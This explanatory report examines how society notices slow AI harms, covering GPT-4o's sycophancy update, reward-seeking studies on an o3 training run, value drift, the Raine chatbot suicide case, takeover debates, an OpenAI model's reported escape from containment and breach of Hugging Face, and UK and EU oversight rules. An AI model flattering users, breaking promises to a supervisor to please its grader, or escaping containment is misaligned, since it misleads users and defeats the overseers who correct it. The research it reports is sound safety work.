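Drift in an AI system is easier to document, and the best-known case was unusually fast. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model much more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

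OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what the model remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

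OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning. Scores on its standard sets of test questions generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before its release said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

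Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. One user complained on OpenAI's forum that it called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, heard from several journalists who were planning stories about it.

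By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on Tuesday. OpenAI had withdrawn the update five days after it started the release. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

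Society did not attenuate this risk. The change had a date, a company to blame and screenshots anyone could understand. OpenAI first explained it publicly within a week, and Willison compared the company's second, fuller account to the reports engineers write after a service outage.

### The same change over a year

If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of sycophancy over a year, its tests and users would probably have missed most of it. Users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's, but few would have remembered clearly how it answered a year earlier. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If it had spread the change evenly over five such updates, the testers who found the whole change only slightly off would have had to notice a fifth of it each time.

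User trials would have been little help, because they measure whether people prefer a new version to the current one. If people like slightly more flattery, each small increase will pass. Comparing the final version with one from a year earlier would not help either, since users might prefer the final version by an even larger margin. OpenAI needed a test that treated flattery as a fault even when users liked it.

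Small steps can add up to a decline even when nobody's preferences are biased. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses developers who repeatedly try several changes to a model and keep the one that scores best, provided it appears to be an improvement. Suppose that every proposed change makes the model worse by 0.1 points, but that in 30 percent of rounds random error makes at least one change look like a gain. The model will lose 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points per round on average, or 3 points in 100 rounds, even though every accepted change scored as an improvement. This result assumes a fresh set of test questions each round, whereas developers usually reuse them, which may make them more cautious about accepting changes. The analysis concerns performance rather than values, but the arithmetic would be the same for a score that measured honesty.

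A slow drift towards extreme behavior would probably still lead to complaints, though much later. Calling a user divine is absurd even if the model takes a year to start doing it, and new users, or friends looking over someone's shoulder, would not have got used to the flattery. A slow drift that stopped at mild flattery might never cause complaints. OpenAI's new tests make a repeat of this drift less likely, but they cannot detect a change in a trait nobody has thought to test.

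### Drift between stages of training

Researchers have found one such change by comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. In reinforcement learning, a process called the grader scores a model's answers. Developers want the model to do what they intend, but training may instead produce one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This tendency, called reward-seeking, doesn't always lead to bad behavior. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as the developers wanted, so nobody could tell from its behavior alone that anything was wrong.

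Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. If each copy then does what its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party.

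They then applied the method to a training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
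|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A company that had tested the model only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest. To see that its honesty had become conditional, the researchers needed both an early version for comparison and documents describing graders that rewarded different behavior.

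The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also compared four stages of the run on 14 tests involving harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model became more likely to follow the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when those other three conflicted with one another in the documents. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

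It is unclear how common this kind of drift is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the internals of several models and found that the changes from reinforcement learning were small, gradual and mostly related to the format of answers. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally rewrites a model's values. It doesn't contradict the o3 results, because training runs differ and a model can learn to predict its grader without changing much internally.

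### Why traits spread in training

A trait becomes more common in training when answers that show it tend to score higher, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the user and each update multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.05. After one update, the share is about 10.4 percent, a change hardly anyone would notice. After 50 updates, it is about 56 percent.

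Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces this kind of simple illustration with a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model.

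Traits can also pass from one model to another when developers use the first to teach or score the second. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass through a judging model's scores alone. Traits may also change as they pass between models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model that learned from a teacher associated with the color vermilion leaned more towards red and scarlet. Developers who read the training data for signs of an unwanted trait could therefore miss it.

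A model trained only on its own ratings can drift in almost any direction. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model to maximize the scores it gave its own answers. All 60 runs began with the same model but produced noticeably different personas. The original model always denied having feelings, but many of the trained versions claimed to have them. One sounded like a Party loyalist, and another awarded itself "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and people and fixed tests limit drift in commercial models. Those limits weaken if people's own standards are drifting too.

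### Approval and the missing baseline

The attenuation features fit drift in people better than drift in AI systems.

| Attenuation feature | Drift in AI systems | Drift in people |
|---|---|---|
| No datable event | Partial: each release has a date, but a trend across releases does not | Strong: values change over years |
| No identifiable victim | Partial: some users can point to bad advice | Strong: people usually endorse the values they now hold |
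| No one clearly to blame | Weak: one company trains each model | Partial: friends, media and events also change people's values |
| Low dread | Partial: flattery seems harmless, but a deceptive machine does not | Partial: manipulation is frightening, but a friendly assistant is not |
| Benefits to those exposed | Strong: users enjoy agreeable answers | Strong: agreement is pleasant and advice is convenient |
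| Long delay | Partial: a trait can spread within one training run or over many releases | Strong: effects could take years to appear |
| No organized group raising the alarm | Partial: AI safety researchers look for it, but users are not organized | Strong: hardly anyone campaigns about it |
| No measured baseline | Partial: companies can keep old versions, but outsiders often can't test them | Strong: nobody knows what people would value without AI |

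When users like a drift in values, they have less reason to complain about it, and companies treat their approval as evidence that the product is good. OpenAI had such evidence in April 2025. So did Anthropic, whose users gave above-average ratings to Claude conversations that could distort their beliefs or values. As with the Kaspersons' "value-threatening" hazards, the drift also changes the standards by which people judge it.

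For AI systems, companies could supply the missing baseline by keeping their old models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that researchers can often work out what specialized training was about by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it, even while the model processes random text. This method requires both versions of the model. After the GPT-4o update, a user complaining on OpenAI's forum asked, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, when users would get an understanding of "the day-to-day difference in the model". A company could provide that by running the same tests on each version and publishing the results.

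Researchers can't keep an earlier version of a person to compare with the current one. Long-running opinion surveys record what people said they valued in the past, but researchers can't use them to separate AI's influence from everything else that has happened since. If nearly everyone uses AI, few non-users will be left for comparison. Researchers therefore have no benchmark estimate of how much AI is changing people's values, and nobody can yet say whether the limited public concern about it is too weak.

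### When a change in values is an improvement

Values have always changed, and many changes that alarmed people at the time now look like moral progress. Few people today would want an AI system that preserved the majority opinion of 1800 on slavery. Qiu and colleagues use slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a population might converge on, and preventing all drift would create the stagnation they warn about. They also accept that a language model's influence on people need not be harmful or irreversible. A chatbot might make someone more patient, or more concerned about people in other countries, without anyone planning it.

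Evidence that values have changed does not by itself show harm. For an AI system, outsiders can compare the change with what its developers have publicly said they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic. The update was a fault by that standard, even though the trial users liked it. A written standard can be mistaken too, but someone has to decide to change it, and outsiders can dispute the new version.

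People have no such document, and their approval of their own new values proves little. A better test is whether they still endorse the change after learning what caused it and hearing the best case for their old view. Someone who turned against slavery after reading the testimony of enslaved people would probably not change back on learning that the testimony had moved them. But someone whose chatbot had made them surer of being right in every quarrel might well reconsider on learning that it had also agreed with the other side. If people could no longer take the old view seriously enough to answer it, that would be a sign of lock-in. Broken friendships or decisions that people later regretted would also be evidence of harm.

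Randomized experiments could show whether AI caused a change in people's values. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. Researchers could survey participants about their values, give half of them a less agreeable chatbot for a year, and then repeat the survey. AI companies could run much larger experiments because they control the chatbots and can follow the same users for years.

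## Chatbot-linked deaths and sudden AI takeover as comparison cases

Loss of skill, damage to shared knowledge and value drift all build up slowly and leave few obvious victims. To judge how much these traits weaken society's response, we need to compare these risks with AI risks that lack them. Deaths linked to chatbots have dates, victims and a company to blame. A sudden takeover by an AI system would be the most acute AI risk, but it hasn't happened, and informed people disagree about whether it could.

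### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents thought it was a study tool until they got into his phone about a week after his death and found the conversations, as his father, Matthew Raine, told senators in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). If nobody had opened the phone, his death would have been recorded as a suicide with no visible link to AI.

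On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. It alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o and designed the model to make users emotionally dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy and affirming whatever users felt. The lawyers had unusually exact evidence from the chat record. According to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), the Raines' son, Adam, mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages.

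OpenAI and a federal regulator responded quickly. On September 2, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers and sending some sensitive conversations to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders began a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

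Raine and two other parents testified on September 16 at what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls US lawmakers' first major hearing on AI chatbot safety. Two days later, the subcommittee's chair demanded documents from five companies, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month.

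On October 13, 48 days after the Raines sued, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Adam's case can't have prompted the bill, because legislators introduced it in January 2025, before he died, but it may have helped the bill pass.

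In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. One came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The cases against OpenAI moved more slowly. On February 3, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took over the combined proceeding. OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised a feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support.

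Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Four private lawsuits followed the same day, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died. The families' cases were still undecided on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

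### Did ChatGPT cause the death?

OpenAI denies that it did. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had looked for information about suicide elsewhere. In extracts from the filing published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to "misuse" and notes that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected chats that need more context.

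Both sides' facts could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still make matters worse in its other replies, and it can do the most harm to a person who was already at risk. A court has to decide what would probably have happened without ChatGPT, which the transcript can't show.

Lawmakers and regulators acted without waiting for an answer. The case lacked nearly every feature that helps people overlook a hazard, since it had a date, a victim, a defendant and a written record of the chatbot's messages. Lawyers and officials were also prepared to act. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of two organizations that represented Garcia, had existed since 2021, and state attorneys general had spent years suing Meta over harm to children. Bernard and Hendrix note that the new state lawsuits closely resemble those against Meta. A similar death in 2015 might have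 had the same features but no lawyers or officials prepared to act, so the features alone can't fully explain the speed of the response.

The deaths have also drawn attention to slower harms. The state lawsuits allege damage to critical thinking and flattery that builds dependency. OpenAI has added emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. This provides a measured baseline, one of the things slow harms usually lack, although only OpenAI holds the data.

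### One victim and 1.2 million users

Two weeks after California's law, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users might be at risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this equals 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

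This number is uncertain because the signs are rare. If a detection system wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of 800 million users, it would raise 800,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change significantly. More importantly, the number measures distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and a conversation may have helped some of them.

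Altman's estimate has the same limitation. Raine told senators that, according to Altman, 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Altman had reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT. The result reflects ChatGPT's popularity and would be the same if ChatGPT were harmless.

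Nobody has estimated how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, so we have no basis for judging whether the response has been too strong or too weak. There is also no evidence that the response has saved lives. OpenAI reports that an updated model gave 65 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o on difficult cases found 52 percent fewer. But they agreed on what counted as a good answer only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and better answers may not reduce deaths.

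One boy's death might move people more than a figure of 1.2 million because of what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to a larger number of people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants $5 for filling in questionnaires and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

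Later research found a much smaller effect. A 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, meaning that identifying a victim explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in helping. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 work with 1,004 participants and found no detectable effect.

Sympathy for a named person therefore probably explains less of the response to Adam's death than the original experiment suggests. But a named victim matters for practical reasons that a donation experiment leaves out. Adam's parents could sue for wrongful death and testify about their son, and reporters could quote his conversations. Nobody can do these things for an unnamed 0.15 percent, and they don't depend on people feeling more sympathy for one child than for a million.

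### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, AI systems would seize control from humans and might kill people or leave them permanently powerless. One route that worries researchers begins with reward-seeking, since a capable system that had learned to pursue high scores might resist correction.

| Attenuation feature | Chatbot-linked deaths | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No datable event | Weak: each death has a date | Partial: no takeover has happened, but smaller incidents have |
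| No identifiable victim | Weak: families have named their children | Strong: the victims would all be in the future |
| No one clearly to blame | Weak: families can sue the chatbot's maker | Weak: a few companies build the most capable systems |
| Low dread | Weak: parents fear for their children | Weak: the possible outcomes include extinction |
| Benefits to those exposed | Partial: many users value the company and advice | Partial: people benefit from AI, but not from losing control of it |
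| Long delay | Weak: the harm can occur within months | Partial: forecasts range from a few years to never |
| No organized group raising the alarm | Weak: parents, lawyers and state officials are active | Weak: several nonprofits campaign about it |
| No measured baseline | Partial: suicide statistics don't record the use of chatbots | Strong: nobody can calculate a rate from past takeovers |

These features should help takeover attract attention more easily than any of the slow harms. The main obstacle is that no takeover has happened, and an actual one would come too late to serve as a warning, so any signal value has to come from smaller incidents. In one such incident, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and breached Hugging Face, which has already had legal consequences. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' lawsuits cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident,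 and that Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### Amplified by fiction or attenuated for lack of proof

One reading is that society amplifies the risk of takeover. Films have shown machines turning on their makers for more than half a century, giving this danger striking images that slow harms lack. Famous scientists add to the alarm. In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The evidence for a takeover that soon is largely forecasts and laboratory tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, and its best guess was that the claim was correct.

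On the other reading, society attenuates the risk because nobody can point to a takeover that has happened. Fiction may contribute to this, because someone who has seen the danger in a film can easily dismiss it as a film plot. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). METR's conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

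The case for attenuation depends on the size of the possible harm. Even a one in 10,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, about as many as radon causes in the United States in 38 years. If the true chance is anywhere near what Christiano believes, almost any present response is too small. But these probabilities are guesses, so the expected death tolls are too. As with gradual disempowerment, we can call the response too weak only if the pessimists are roughly right, and it may be too strong if the sceptics are right.

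More facts about today's AI may not settle the matter. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and judged that the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 37 percent of the pairs on jobs.

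The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast don't represent experts in general, and the models may have misread some of their arguments, although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The finding still helps explain why an incident like the Hugging Face breach doesn't end the dispute. A pessimist can treat it as a precursor, while an optimist can point out that people discovered and survived the breach.

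### The Harvard survey

Argument can raise concern about takeover without any incident, at least among people willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

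The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of these people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 gave a higher estimate and 6 gave a lower one. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

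The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a pattern.

The audience was atypical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and even before it began their median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap. The matched results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people present, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-authored the study. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

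Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement started at 93 percent and rose to 96, so it had little room to grow. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement. But people can easily agree that something should be a priority when the question doesn't ask what to give up for it. Only 3 percent of researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main worry, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried much more about immediate harms. People may therefore readily call takeover a serious risk when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

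### Speed of reaction and scale of harm

Officials reacted to chatbot-linked deaths without knowing how many there were. The Federal Trade Commission acted 16 days after the Raines sued, and California's law came two weeks before OpenAI's estimate. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet more than three years later, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A sudden AI takeover could do far more harm than chatbots had, but there was no victim and no event that people agreed on.

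This comparison has exceptions. In September 2025 California also passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, even though no catastrophe had occurred. Trump signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments 15 days after the "hoax" remark, so a leader's stated lack of concern doesn't rule out action. Factors other than attenuation can also delay action. Reminding a teenager to take a break costs a company little, whereas measures against takeover might require the company to delay its most valuable product, and experts disagree about which measures would work.

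Even so, dread alone has not produced a response that matches the pessimists' estimates. Slovic found that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, but his respondents were rating hazards on a list they were given. Society can still attenuate a catastrophic risk if most people regard it as speculation or take it seriously only when asked about it. An AI incident that killed identifiable people but left humans in control would probably speed up legislation more than another expert forecast would, though a sudden takeover might happen without such an incident coming first.

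## Whether oversight bodies can notice harm without an incident

Oversight bodies can notice a harm that never produces an incident if someone measures the same thing every year and someone is required to act when it changes. Health agencies do this for drug-resistant infections. Most binding rules for AI so far concern incidents, and most slow harms would never meet the definition of an incident.

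### Two lists of risks in the United Kingdom

The British government publishes separate lists of acute and chronic risks. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples of chronic risks.

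Officials score each acute risk on five-point scales for likelihood and impact. For likelihood, they estimate the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen within five years, or within two years if the cause is malicious, such as a cyberattack. They base the impact score on the most severe of seven kinds of consequence, including casualties, economic loss and environmental damage. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets 4 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 5 to 25 percent, and 5 for impact. The 2026 register contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios.

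The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, does not score likelihood or impact, because the government considered the usual methods less effective for risks that are already under way and affect one another. It instead reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped the connections between risks. The list has 26 entries but only 25 assessments, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption.

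A likelihood score is of little use to planners once a process has begun. AI is nearly certain to affect employment within five years, and planners need to know how much and how fast. But the analysis doesn't replace the scores with another measure. Readers can't tell whether officials consider AI a bigger problem than plant pests, which are also on the list, and the next edition will have no figure showing whether AI's effects have grown.

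### What the chronic list covers

The four-page AI assessment concentrates on the most capable models. It discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated market power and job losses, which could reduce income tax revenue. It calls monitoring AI's influence on employment "crucial", but describes none of its three examples of mitigation as doing this. The examples are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; a health service AI laboratory; and a laboratory for AI security research.

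The assessments cover slow harms unevenly. Disinformation has its own assessment. The AI assessment mentions "deskilling" once, as a possible benefit, because simpler jobs would be open to more people. It doesn't discuss whether people might lose skills they already have, or whether AI might change what people value.

The assessment of global technology companies comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment. It warns that a few dominant companies could threaten to leave unless governments lower taxes and relax regulation, which might weaken governments' control. By its calculation, this risk directly affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it. It concludes that measures against other risks won't do much to reduce this one, so it needs its own. But the assessment is about the power of companies, and people could lose influence to AI even in an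 economy with many small companies.

The analysis is for emergency planners, businesses, academics and policymakers, but it imposes no requirements. It recommends workshops in which they combine several risks, imagine the consequences up to 20 years ahead and choose three responses. The mitigations it lists "may not represent current government policy". The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

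The firmest duty to consider chronic risks applies when the government updates its assessment of acute risks. The officials responsible for each risk must now show how chronic risks contribute to emergencies and make them worse. Loss of skill could get attention this way. The 2026 register adds "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and such a failure would be more dangerous if hospital staff could no longer work without AI. Damage to shared knowledge might also qualify, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a new section on interference in democracy, which includes deterioration of the online information space. However, the duty does not cover slow harms that never make an emergency worse.

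### Does a separate list raise attention?

A list of chronic risks can give officials a reason to think about a slow harm before a disaster. It can also give them somewhere to put a risk they don't intend to act on. In February 2026, for example, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. A sudden loss of control would be an acute risk, so Jarvis was answering a question about an emergency by pointing to the list of chronic risks.

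Jarvis also mentioned a third list, the AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he said covers the full spectrum of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control. The register is internal, so outsiders can't check which slow harms it contains, whether officials have scored them or who is responsible for each. One parliamentary answer is weak evidence about how a government sets its priorities, and officials may be doing more in private than the public documents show.

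Testing whether the chronic list works would mean checking whether departments changed their budgets or policies after a risk appeared on it. Antibiotic resistance is on the list, but the government was already acting on it. A national plan published in 2024 aims to cut antibiotic use in people by 5 percent from its 2019 level by 2029. The plan gives officials a baseline, a target and a deadline, all of which the AI assessment lacks. These probably do more to keep a slow risk in view than an entry on a list.

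### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts. An incident or malfunction of the system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

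- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. They have 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts infrastructure or involves an infringement that affects people in several countries.

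The Commission wants these reports to give early warning of "potentially harmful patterns", and parts of the draft would help. The draft counts indirect harm, such as a bank refusing someone a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable. It also counts serious psychological illness as harm to health. For environmental damage, it refers to existing law that requires authorities to consider the site's earlier condition and whether the damage is reversible. The draft has no similar provision for the earlier condition of people's skills or of public debate.

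The causation test is the main obstacle for slow harms. It requires that the harm "in its concrete form" would have been unlikely to occur without the incident or malfunction. Someone therefore has to connect the AI system to a particular injury, but a slow harm may be visible only in statistics. The draft also excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, and a company could try to describe excessive reliance on its product as such an error.

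The Commission also filters reports deliberately. Breaches of rights count only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, because otherwise authorities might receive many reports that need no action. In the terms of the 1988 framework, the regulator is a station that has decided in advance which signals to drop. Filtering makes sense for each report on its own, but many minor breaches by different systems could form a pattern that no authority sees.

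Hardly any company has to report yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the reporting duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption is poorly suited to slow harms, because it covers the oldest systems, which people have relied on for longest.

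Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health. They may report several similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Grouping could reveal a pattern, but only among events the company has already recognized as incidents. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, and a gradual loss of skill might never be resolved.

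### California's "single incident"

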